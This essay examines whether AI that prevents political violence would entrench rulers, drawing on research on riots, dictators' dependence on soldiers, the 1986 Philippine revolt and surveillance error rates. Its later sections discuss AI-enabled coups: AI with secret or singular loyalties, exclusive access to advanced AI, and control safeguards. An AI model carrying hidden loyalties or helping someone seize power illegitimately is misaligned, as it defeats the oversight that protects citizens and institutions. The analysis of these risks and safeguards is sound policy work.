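Violence may also push voters towards politicians who promise order. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examines how protests led by Black Americans affected the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. Wasow tracked counties across these elections, comparing those within 100 miles of a recent protest with those farther away. He focused on counties that were at least 90% white to see how white people voted. His main source on violent protests covered events that involved at least 30 people and caused detectable injury or damage, so his findings concern riots rather than coups or assassinations.

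Nearby peaceful protests raised the Democratic vote share in these counties by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent ones lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. The Democrats were then the party of civil rights, so the rioters appear to have helped their opponents.

Counties near riots may have differed from the rest in ways that Wasow could not measure, so he turned to the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968. Fewer people riot in the rain, and the weather that week had nothing to do with politics. If rain affected the November vote only by preventing riots, then comparing wet places with dry ones shows the riots' effect, much as an experiment would. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument. Wasow estimated that the riots reduced the Democratic vote share by between 5.6 and 7.9 percentage points in mostly white counties.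 As a check, he looked at rain earlier in April and after 10 April, when there were few protests, and found no significant link to the vote.

He then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April riots. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who narrowly lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulations.

Newspapers seem to have spread the effect to voters who never saw a protest. Articles about peaceful protests were more likely to mention marches and civil rights, while those about violent protests used words such as "riot" and "loot". When police attacked peaceful marchers, the coverage grew but was still mostly about rights. Civil rights leaders understood this and chose Birmingham and Selma in Alabama partly because the police chiefs there had short tempers. So the state's violence helped the movement, and a police force that could have stopped the marches without hurting anyone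 would have denied it some of its best publicity.

### How far to trust the estimates

The main criticism is that rain may have affected the outcome in ways other than by preventing riots. In *Rain, rain, go away* (2025), Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to the weather. Each is a possible way for rain to affect an outcome other than through the cause being studied. Mellon calculated that many of these links are strong enough to overturn existing results, and he considers this a strong reason to doubt every study that uses weather in this way. The rain of April 1968, for example, would have kept peaceful mourners at home as well as rioters, and Wasow's method would attribute any effect of the mourners' absence to the riots. His checks on other weeks cannot rule this out, because there were few gatherings in those weeks for rain to disrupt.

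Measuring rainfall is another problem. Gaurav Sood, quoted in *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), notes that researchers can define rain by its amount, duration or the area it covers, and probably choose whichever definition gives the strongest result. A single storm also soaks many neighbouring counties, so Wasow had far fewer independent comparisons than counties.

When Wasow compared counties near the April riots with similar counties elsewhere, he found that the Democrats lost 1.6 to 1.8 points. This estimate is less than a third of the rain-based one and is safer to use. His simulation assumed a loss of 1.96 points, so it does not depend on the larger estimates, but it also assumed that every vote Humphrey lost went to Nixon.

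Research on other protests is more mixed. Enos, Kaufman and Sands studied the 1992 Los Angeles riot in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* According to The Monkey Cage's *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire* (2018), support for spending on schools rose most among voters living nearest the riot, and unprecedented numbers of people registered to vote, mostly as Democrats. Peaceful protest can also backfire. Anderson, Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Civil Rights Protests and Election Outcomes* that the nonviolent protests of the 1968 Poor People's Campaign lowered the Democratic vote in the South.

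The effect of protests can also change over time. *Weather to protest*, by Klein Teeselink and Melios, found that the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 first caused a conservative backlash but had raised the Democratic vote by November. Dolan (2026), in *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash*, reports that the gain was between 1.2 and 1.8 points in counties with protests. *Weather to protest* also used rain as an instrument, so Mellon's criticism applies to it. Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest and took place near a peak of racial tension, which makes the two difficult to compare.

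Wasow's findings support the claim that violence can hurt the cause it is meant to serve, but they are weaker evidence that preventing violence leaves incumbents no safer. The Democrats held the White House in 1968, and the riots seem to have contributed to their defeat. In three out of four simulations, the governing party would have stayed in power if the riots had been prevented. This would not have been entrenchment, but it does mean that violence helps whichever party voters trust to restore order, which is sometimes the opposition.

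### Dahl on why governments tolerate opponents

Where there are no fair elections, the peaceful remedies exist only if the government allows them. Dahl, in *Polyarchy* (1971), asked when a government that bans organised opposition will begin to permit it. He called a country a polyarchy if most adults can take part in politics and opponents may openly compete for power. He proposed three axioms:

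1. A government is more likely to tolerate an opposition as the expected costs of toleration fall.
2. It is more likely to tolerate an opposition as the expected costs of suppression rise.
3. The more the costs of suppression exceed the costs of toleration, the better the chance of a competitive regime.

AI that prevented political violence would make toleration less risky for rulers, who could let opponents organise without worrying that a rally would become an armed uprising. It would also make suppression less risky, because opponents could not fight back when police closed their offices. The axioms imply that the first change favours toleration and the second favours suppression, so we cannot use them to predict which will happen unless we know the size of each change.

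Each cost has a violent part and a peaceful part. Let V be the violence that rulers expect if they tolerate their opponents, including revenge after they leave office, and let P be what they would lose by giving up power peacefully. Let R be the violence that suppression might provoke, and C its peaceful costs, such as police wages, strikes and foreign sanctions. As a simplification, suppose that a ruler tolerates opponents whenever

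C + R > P + V.

If AI prevented all violence, V and R would both be zero, and the ruler would tolerate opponents only if C > P. The gap between the two sides of the inequality would change by V − R, so preventing violence favours toleration when rulers expect more violence from opponents they tolerate than from opponents they suppress.

### A ruler who fears death and a ruler who fears defeat

Suppose one ruler expects to be killed after losing office, perhaps because of past massacres, and has P = 3 and V = 7. Another could retire safely but badly wants to stay, so P = 6 and V = 0. The burden of suppression is the same for both, with C = 5 and R = 3. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

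| What the ruler fears | What AI prevents | Cost of toleration | Cost of suppression | What the ruler does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death after losing office | Nothing | 10 | 8 | Suppresses |
| Death after losing office | Violence | 3 | 5 | Tolerates |
| Death after losing office | Violence and most peaceful resistance | 3 | 2 | Suppresses |
| Only losing office | Nothing | 6 | 8 | Tolerates |
| Only losing office | Violence | 6 | 5 | Suppresses |
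| Only losing office | Violence and most peaceful resistance | 6 | 2 | Suppresses |

The same system makes the frightened ruler more tolerant and the safe ruler less tolerant. In the rows where AI also prevents most peaceful resistance, C falls to 2 and both rulers suppress their opponents. The gain in the frightened ruler's case therefore depends on whether a government can limit such a system to preventing violence.

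It also depends on who controls the system afterwards, because the frightened ruler has to believe that it will still offer protection once an opponent is in charge. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the prime minister of Pakistan, lost power in a coup in 1977, and two years later the new regime hanged him after a trial. A system that stopped assassins but obeyed the government would not have saved him. The opposition can promise a departing ruler safety, but it could break the promise later, like the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. If the system gives whoever is in office overwhelming force, losing office becomes more dangerous, and V rises instead of falling.

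Dahl expected political competition to last where government and opposition are both secure. The government is secure when it loses little by tolerating the opposition, and the opposition is secure when the government would lose a lot by suppressing it. AI that protected only the government would make only one side secure. To make both secure, it would also have to protect opponents from the police and former rulers from their successors, so no government could have the power to switch it off or redirect it.

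Even that would not be enough to make the safe ruler tolerant, because this ruler never feared violence after leaving office. With R gone, only peaceful responses to suppression can deter the ruler. Some of these come from strikers and foreign governments, but a crackdown also requires police officers to make the arrests and officials to process them, and they may refuse.

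## The view that rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials

No ruler can put down a revolt alone. Some people therefore think that a ruler's survival depends less on public anger than on whether soldiers, police and officials obey. On their view, crowds rarely defeat a state willing to shoot, and rulers fall when the people who enforce their orders defect. David Hume made a similar point in 1741, when he wrote that a sultan of Egypt could drive his harmless subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

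The Arab uprisings of 2011 seem to fit this view. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, points out that police and internal security agencies do the everyday repression in most dictatorships but lack the people and equipment to suppress tens of thousands of protesters. The ruler then has to call on soldiers. In Tunisia and Egypt, the army refused to put down the protests, and both presidents soon fell. In Libya and Syria, the army stayed loyal at first, and long wars followed. Bahrain's monarchy survived with the help of 1,200 troops from Saudi Arabia.

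Someone who thinks that the threat of revolt restrains rulers could reply that soldiers defect because the crowd is large. If officers change sides only once they expect the ruler to lose, their defection results from the revolt's success more than it causes it. If the size of the crowd decides the outcome, AI surveillance that keeps people at home will protect even a ruler whose army is unhappy, but if the outcome depends on obedience, the ruler remains at risk as long as soldiers can refuse orders.

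Svolik's comparison gives some support to the defection view, because the armies already differed before the protests began. Tunisia's army had few privileges to lose. Many Syrian officers were Alawites, members of the same minority sect as President Bashar al-Asad, and had reason to fear that they would fall with him. But the comparison covers only a handful of countries in one year, so it cannot settle the question.

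### The ruler's two problems

Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that every dictator faces conflict with both the majority excluded from power (the problem of authoritarian control) and the generals, party leaders and officials who help the dictator rule (the problem of authoritarian power-sharing). Most earlier research focused on the masses, although insiders removed more than two-thirds of the dictators who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008.

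Power-sharing is difficult because no court can make a dictator keep a bargain. His allies can only threaten to overthrow him. Suppose he takes a little more power than they agreed, perhaps by putting a relative in charge of the palace guard. The loss is small and a rebellion might fail, so the allies may accept it. After several such steps he may be too strong for them to remove. Svolik calls the situation before this point contested autocracy and the situation after it established autocracy, and he thinks that few dictators reach the second. Those who do have little to fear from their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi.

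Committees that meet regularly can slow this process by making it obvious when the ruler breaks the rules. In China, they restrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who were about as strong as their allies, but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, whose followings were much larger than anyone else's. Svolik concludes that such institutions fail unless somebody could still remove the ruler by force. Locke made the same argument about the people, while Svolik's is about a few dozen insiders.

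Both problems involve the army, because the weapons, money and organisation that let soldiers defeat an uprising also let them overthrow the ruler. Svolik calls this a moral hazard, the economists' term for when someone who acts on another person's behalf can exploit the position. A dictator who keeps the army weak to reduce the risk of a coup risks being overthrown by an uprising instead.

Tunisia's presidents deliberately kept the army small and poorly equipped, and barred soldiers from joining even the ruling party. When some soldiers tried to take part in the party's 1979 congress, President Habib Bourguiba refused to attend and dismissed the defence minister. These policies kept the army out of politics for decades, but when protests overwhelmed the police in 2011, the army chief had no reason to rescue Bourguiba's successor and refused to help.

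Cuba in the 1930s shows the opposite risk. President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that would have expanded the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress complied because it expected a coup otherwise.

Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, found that military intervention is most likely when the threat from the masses, and so the ruler's need for the army, is moderate. The army is usually too weak to intervene when the threat is slight, and it has no need to when the threat is severe, because the government gives soldiers whatever they ask for. When the threat is moderate, each side tests how far it can push the other, and sometimes one of them misjudges.

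AI that prevents unrest could therefore make a coup more likely if it were only partly effective. If it reduced the threat of unrest from severe to moderate, the ruler might start refusing the army's demands while the army was still strong enough to act. The ruler would be safer only if the threat kept falling. Svolik's data compare countries and do not track one country as its surveillance improves, so this is a reason for caution about the effects of such a system rather than a forecast.

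### The Philippines in 1986

Ferdinand Marcos had ruled the Philippines for twenty years when he claimed victory over Corazon Aquino in an election on 7 February 1986. Few of his opponents believed the result. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Marcos's fall*, a group of reformist officers had already planned to storm the presidential palace and set the attack for the early hours of 23 February. The government discovered the plan the day before, or one of the plotters leaked it.

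The discovery did not stop the revolt. The officers knew they faced arrest, so they occupied the defence ministry and a nearby military base, and brought in the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and General Fidel Ramos. They had 400 to 500 troops. Marcos's forces set up artillery within range and could probably have destroyed the rebels.

Civilians made the rebels' base much harder to attack. According to Origins' *The People Power Revolution, Philippines 1986*, Cardinal Jaime Sin, the Archbishop of Manila, called on Filipinos to support the protests, and thousands of people surrounded the base. To attack it, soldiers would have had to kill unarmed people, including nuns and priests who stood in front of armoured vehicles.

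The Inquirer's *Timeline* (2014) traces how the chain of command broke down on 24 February. At dawn an air force strike wing landed its helicopters inside the rebel camp and defected. Two fighter pilots with orders to bomb the camp tilted their wings and flew away. A marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, had his guns trained on the camp when a general ordered him to fire. He answered that his men were looking for maps. Twenty minutes later the general repeated the order, and Balbas said he was still positioning the cannons. His marines withdrew around noon, and Marcos left the country the next day. The Inquirer's *Edsa ’86* reports that the commander of the armoured vehicles had refused repeated orders to fire because "too many innocent people would be killed".

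Neither the crowd nor the mutineers would have had much chance alone, because the crowd had no weapons and the few hundred mutineers could not have held out against artillery. Together they left Marcos's officers unable to obey orders without committing a massacre. Even so, a rebel captain told The Christian Science Monitor that their success was "sheer luck".

Several of the events that helped the rebels depended on Marcos's side lacking information. Balbas could stall because the general did not know where Balbas's guns were pointing. An intelligence officer who had secretly changed sides exaggerated the rebels' strength to Balbas. The chief of staff could not find a rebel radio station close to the palace, and at 6.30 in the morning the station announced that Marcos had fled, more than a day before he did. Better surveillance might have exposed Balbas's excuses and forced him to choose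 between firing and openly refusing. But the helicopter pilots made their decision openly, and surveillance could not have made them attack.

### Watching the enforcers

AI could affect obedience by helping rulers watch the people who enforce their orders, replace them, or build a force that answers to a single office. Watching them requires the least new technology. Software can search officers' messages, travel and spending for signs of a plot. The tradeoff between false positives and missed opponents that Anastasopoulos and Lian described is also less severe here, because perhaps only a few hundred officers are positioned to lead a coup. A ruler can also transfer every officer whose loyalty seems doubtful without proving anything.

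Such monitoring could help a ruler move from contested to established autocracy. Allies who want to resist a power grab have to talk to one another first, and they may not dare if they think the ruler is listening. But a ruler who no longer fears the generals may have to fear the head of the agency that runs the monitoring. In Dragu and Przeworski's model, security agents can exploit a ruler through corruption as well as political influence.

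### Replacing them

If machines enforced a government's orders, fewer people could refuse to carry them out. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. They think the security forces restrain a government in two ways. Soldiers may overthrow a government that badly mistreats them or the communities they come from, or let others overthrow it. Individual soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. AI would weaken both restraints, and it could detect and shut down protests before they put any pressure on the government.

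Governments could come to need their citizens less without anyone planning to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because it saves money and they fear falling behind rival states. People might welcome the results, which could include less crime and better public services. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring citizens whose work or cooperation it no longer needed. On this account, political violence could fall while the public lost influence, with few people noticing the loss.

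Kulveit and colleagues cite oil states as a partial precedent, since these states need little tax from their citizens and are less accountable as a result. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's need for taxpayers may matter more for citizens winning political rights than for keeping them. Oil states also still need soldiers and clerks, some of whom have overthrown their rulers. No state has yet been able to do without taxpayers and soldiers at the same time, so the argument is hard to test in advance.

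### Loyalty to one office

A machine that replaces a soldier has to take orders from somebody. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if that were one person. They count self-coups as coups, and they identify three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** AI systems in the army or government openly obey one leader. A president could argue that this is proper, since the president already commands the armed forces.
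- **Secret loyalty.** AI systems appear to serve an institution but really serve someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

AI with secret loyalties would recreate the moral hazard Svolik describes, in which a ruler relies on armed forces that could turn against him. A ruler who replaces an unreliable army with machines would depend on whoever designs and can inspect them instead of on his officers. If the supplier's AI is much more advanced than the government's, the ruler may be unable to tell whose orders the machines would follow in a crisis.

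Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards for each risk. They say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and should spread command over it among several officials, so that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Companies should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to build hidden loyalties into other systems. Outside auditors should have access to the models and their training data, and legislatures should know what the most capable systems can do.

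A leader who wanted to seize power could remove many of these safeguards first. Forethought replies that removing some of them would require another party's consent. For example, a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI supplier alone. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would attempt a coup only if an easy chance arose. That seems reasonable for established democracies, but the safeguards offer little to people whose ruler already controls the legislature, the auditors and the suppliers.

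In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the objection that other people would also have powerful AI and could use it to stop a coup. The strength of this objection depends on how many people have access to the best systems. Davidson expects only a few companies to have them, and perhaps only a few executives within those companies. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up".

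Leaders could also use the safeguards as an excuse to concentrate control of AI, which the safeguards are meant to prevent. A president could say that rivals might use AI to seize power, then put political allies in charge of the AI companies as a precaution.

### Harder for colonels, easier for presidents

The same machines could prevent one kind of seizure of power and assist another. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that the outcome of a military coup depends on which side soldiers expect to win. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they back that side. Plotters with a few battalions can therefore succeed by capturing a radio station and announcing that the army supports them, if those who disagree stay silent.

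That method would fail against machines that ignored the radio and obeyed only authorised commanders. The colonels would need to hack the machines or hold the authority to command them. A president already has that authority and would not need to persuade anyone. There would be no reluctant soldiers like those in South Korea in 2024, so the outcome would depend on how the designers had set the machines to respond to an unlawful order.

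Keeping power afterwards could also become easier. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because discontent was so widespread that it could not run the country. Officers whose machines did the work of the civil service would not face that pressure.

Automation would probably make conventional coups rarer without making power any harder to seize. The opportunity would pass from junior officers to heads of government and people who control AI companies. In a country with fair elections, the lower risk of a military coup would not make up for the higher risk of a power grab by the elected leader. In an established dictatorship, automation would remove the people who have most often ended dictators' rule.

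This argument concerns AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials, and no state has yet replaced its army or police with machines. Face matching and watchlists give police better information, but an officer still has to act on an alert and can choose to ignore it. A government with excellent surveillance may therefore be as vulnerable to defection as Marcos was.

### How long such a regime could last

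A dictator whose machines always obeyed would still grow old and die. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that revolt from below had little to do with how totalitarian regimes ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China were changed from the top by less committed leaders after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan also thought that richer and freer countries abroad undermined the rulers' confidence in their own system, so he worried most about a totalitarian world government.

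Caplan's account supports the view that insiders matter more than crowds. On his account, AI would make a regime last much longer only if it solved succession, by ensuring that the next ruler wanted the same things as the current one.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. People die, and they forget or reinterpret what an institution's founders wanted, but a digital system can store a detailed record of those wishes with error correction, so that no information is lost. Many copies of the system can check one another, and if one starts to behave differently, the others can restore it from the original. When something happens that the founders never anticipated, the institution can consult an AI that reasons as they would have.

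Their conclusion is about what is feasible, and it depends on two demanding conditions. The AI would have to pursue the founders' goals reliably, and the institution would have to be safe from outsiders. They thought it would be safe if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and defend it. A dictator in one medium-sized country could not meet the second condition, because a stronger state could still invade.

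A ruler would also have to decide whether to keep the power to change the AI's instructions. If he kept it, the next ruler would eventually inherit it and could relax the regime, as Stalin's successors did. If he gave it up, he could not correct his own mistakes and would have to obey a machine that enforced his earlier opinions, which many dictators might not accept. AI could therefore entrench a regime for much longer than any has lasted so far without making it permanent.

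### AI that refuses

If AI replaces the soldiers who might have refused orders, AI companies could try to make the AI refuse instead. Anthropic has adopted this idea for its AI model, Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic trains Claude to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. They want Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands". A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review website article, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. According to the passage, Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

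Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* instead places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027 onwards. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

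Human control protects people from AI that acts on its own, but it does not determine which human should be in control. In a self-coup, a machine could obey every shutdown command and still remove legislators from parliament for the president. A model can act as a check on rulers only if it sometimes refuses a person with real authority, so somebody has to decide when that authority ends.

Askell and colleagues offer some tests of legitimacy: whether someone is gaining power through a process that people widely recognise as fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person is acting openly. A president who secretly ordered troops to close the legislature would fail these tests. They are harder to apply to the Philippines in 1986. The legislature had proclaimed Marcos the winner of the election, so in law he was the president and the officers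 in the camp were mutineers who had planned to storm his palace. A model that simply followed the law might have obeyed the order to shell them. To refuse on the grounds that Marcos was not the legitimate president, it would have had to decide within hours that the official result was fraudulent.

The soldiers may have refused without settling that question. The armour commander said he refused because innocent people would die. A rule against attacking unarmed people is easier to apply than a rule against helping illegitimate rulers, because nobody has to determine who the rightful president is. The easier rule also protects less, because a government could obey it while arresting the opposition's leaders one at a time.

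Filan objected that AI that strictly followed the law could make states too stable. The United States exists because some British subjects broke the law, and he thought it healthy that parts of a state can sometimes break away illegally. Davidson accepted that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. He suggested that in a crisis an AI could predict what the highest court's judges would decide if they acted in good faith. That might work in a country with respected courts, but it would be of little use to people whose constitution denies them the vote, because honest judges there would enforce the exclusion.

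Davidson pointed out that once an army relies on AI, the machines will do something in a constitutional crisis, so whoever trains them has already chosen a side, perhaps without noticing. Companies now make much of that choice. A writer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, asks what gives Anthropic the authority to issue a constitution for Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the document does not specify who must approve changes. A company whose models could disable an army would be the kind of judge over the sovereign that Hobbes warned against.

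But the company's power is limited because governments can choose what they buy. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that Claude's constitution does not govern the version deployed to the US military, and describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. A government that dislikes a model's refusals can demand a different version, go to another supplier or train its own. An owner can replace a disobedient model much faster than a government can replace a disobedient army, which takes years. Soldiers may also resist being replaced, while a model that accepts human control will not.

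Refusal may also not be enough. Balbas's stalling worked because Marcos had few other units that would fire. Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated force could be enough to stage a coup if the other nine-tenths were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. To stop that, some of the machines would have to actively defend the constitution, but Microsoft's code is intended to rule out machines that may use force on their own judgment.

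Davidson has proposed a compromise in which one company's AI would control a military robot and another company's AI could shut it down. A hidden loyalty in one system would then not be enough to take control of the robot, and neither system would have to be given permission to attack anyone. But the government would have to buy both systems and leave the shutdown power in place. A ruler who wanted machines because soldiers might refuse orders would have little reason to agree to that.

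## The view that AI cannot prevent revolt reliably

A ruler whose machines obeyed every order would still have to tell them whom to stop. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI will never be able to predict this well enough to make a regime safe. Their argument is only about prediction, so a government could still protect itself by closing off streets or identifying people afterwards.

### The calibration dilemma

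A system that predicts opposition gives each person or message a risk score, and officials choose the threshold above which the police act. With a low threshold, the police catch more real opponents but also punish more harmless people, who then resent the government and learn that obedience does not keep them safe. With a high threshold, fewer innocent people suffer, but more opponents escape notice and the ruler may mistake their silence for calm. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They expect governments to tighten control at sensitive moments and then loosen it abruptly when the public reacts, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash".

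On this view, better AI would not end the dilemma because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials distort the data.

### Ten threats in a million people

Suppose ten people in a city of one million are real threats, and a system flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else. It will flag about ten threats and about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. If both rates were 99.99%, it would flag about 100 harmless people, and roughly one flagged person in eleven would be a threat.

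The police could instead keep the 99% system and raise its threshold. The number of threats they would miss depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. The second and third rows of this table assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

| System | Threats flagged, out of 10 | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Same system, higher threshold | 8.2 | 100 |
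| Same system, higher threshold still | 6.5 | 10 |
| 99.99% accurate | 10.0 | 100 |
| 99% accurate, then an independent 99% check | 9.8 | 100 |
| 99% accurate, then a check that repeats half of the false positives | 9.8 | 5,050 |

The table shows the dilemma, but it also shows that police could do better than the example of 10,000 false positives suggests. A city's police force could investigate 108 people and find eight of the ten threats. Missing the other two would matter a great deal if they were assassins but very little if they were organising a strike. However, 99% accuracy is a generous assumption for a system that predicts what people will do, and a less accurate system would miss many more threats at the same number of false positives.

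### Why a second check helps less than it should

Suppose everyone the system flags goes through a second check, which is also 99% accurate and whose errors are independent of the system's. It would clear all but 100 of the 10,000 harmless people, and a third such check would leave only one. Each check would miss about 1% of the real threats. So independent checks could almost eliminate the false alarms that arise because real threats are rare.

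Errors are seldom independent, though. Two checks tend to make the same mistake if they use the same data or if the second reviewer knows what the first concluded. If half of the false positives came from something that misled both checks, such as a wrong entry in a police file, about 5,000 harmless people would remain under suspicion.

Police in the Indian state of Telangana use a check of this kind. According to the Deccan Herald, the police software compares a face with a central database of photographs and ranks the possible matches. An officer then compares the pictures by eye and looks for other evidence. The officer can catch some errors. Fortune (2022) reported that when an official in Hyderabad, the state capital, scanned a female reporter's face in January 2022, the app returned five possible matches to criminals, three of whom were men. But because the software selects the faces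 that look most like the suspect's, the officer has to judge the pictures that are easiest to confuse.

Poor image quality can cause both the software and the officer to make mistakes. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) notes that face recognition outperforms many traditional forensic methods on high-quality images, but that researchers have rarely tested it on poor ones. The Hans India reported that officials in Telangana who used a different face-recognition app at municipal elections put its accuracy at up to 80%, which they blamed partly on bad lighting in polling booths.

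The most detailed evidence on the underlying data comes from Tamil Nadu, another southern state. *India is Building Surveillance Infrastructure on Broken Data and Bad Policing* (Babu, 2026) describes fieldwork with the police who use a face-recognition app there and the clerks who fill its database. Software often garbled Tamil names when converting them into English letters, and hurried clerks left fields empty. The clerks' superiors also told them to collect photographs of "bad characters" and "suspects", including people not involved in any case. An officer's suspicion can therefore put someone in the database, and another officer may later treat a match as independent confirmation of that suspicion.

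Some officers told Babu that they had detained people on instinct even after the app found no match. Checks cannot protect innocent people if the police can ignore the results. Adding more layers of software may therefore remove far fewer mistakes than we would expect if the checks were independent. Babu studied ordinary policing and did not measure an error rate, so the research cannot show how well such a system would find rebels.

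### People who hide and officials who distort

People who know that the police are watching for certain words or movements start to avoid them. They invent slang, leave their phones at home or talk in person. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. A model trained on last year's behaviour then looks for signs that opponents no longer give. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control.

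Hiding also makes it harder for the opposition to organize. A dozen plotters can manage without phones, but a movement that wants 100,000 people in a square has to tell them where to go, and the police can read the same announcement. Adaptation therefore probably protects conspiracies better than mass protests.

Officials distort the data because their careers depend on what the data show. If the central government rewards stability, local officials may leave incidents out of their reports, and if it demands vigilance, they may exaggerate threats. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reasons to overstate how reliable the systems are. The ruler still receives precise figures, and may trust them more because a computer produced them.

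Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people who fear punishment reveal less useful information in the data used to train AI, so the most repressive governments get the worst systems. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reprints the abstract of an earlier version, in which Yang tested this with data on censorship in China. Yang found that AI censored less accurately where past censorship and repression had been greater. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people reveal what they really think and the government most needs to know it. More data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem, but data from free countries helped, so a dictatorship can partly make up for its own citizens' silence by using foreign data.

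### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real political views in public. Kuran (1989) used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the people who lead them.

In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference, x, which runs from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition. One person cannot change the outcome, so people choose a side in public by weighing only how others will treat them and how much they dislike lying. Someone sides with the opposition when

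F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

S is the share of support that the person expects the opposition to have. F is the reward for siding with the opposition and f is the reward for siding with the government, and each grows with that side's support. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer a person's public position is to their private one. As S rises, joining the opposition becomes more attractive, so people with milder grievances begin to switch, which raises S further.

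A simpler example shows how sudden the change can be. Ten people all dislike the government. One will protest alone, two will join once they see two others protesting, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. Only the first person protests, and the other nine seem loyal. If one of the two who needed to see two protesters becomes a little angrier and needs to see only one, that person joins, which brings in the next, and soon all ten are protesting.

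A secret police force that counted dissidents beforehand would have found only one. It could have learned from private messages that the other nine were unhappy, but the outcome depended on how many fellow protesters each needed to see before joining. They may not have known this themselves, and if they hadn't yet decided, AI could not have found the answer in any record.

Kuran describes an intelligence agency and two revolutionary leaders who misjudged how close a revolution was. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, the CIA judged his position very secure. The following spring, his chief opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, privately told associates that the Shah would manage to put down the unrest. In early 1917, weeks before revolution broke out in Russia, Lenin said in a talk in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see it.

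The theory is difficult to test because nobody can observe these thresholds in advance. A quiet country may be full of hidden anger, or most of its people may be fairly content. Kuran's argument gives rulers a reason to distrust apparent calm, but nobody can use it to identify which quiet countries are close to revolt.

### East Germany in 1989

East Germany is a good test because few governments have watched their people so closely. By 1988 its secret police, the Ministry for State Security (Stasi), had more than 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files after reunification. The country had 16 million people, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), or roughly 57 for every Stasi employee or informer.

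The Stasi knew the organised opposition well. On 1 June 1989 it reported about 160 groups with 2,500 members, including 600 leaders and a "hard core" of about 60, several of whom it named (*Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, translated in German History in Documents and Images). The 2,500 did not include sympathisers. The Stasi mostly blamed foreign enemies for the groups' existence, and it admitted that attempts to reduce their number had failed because new groups replaced those that dissolved.

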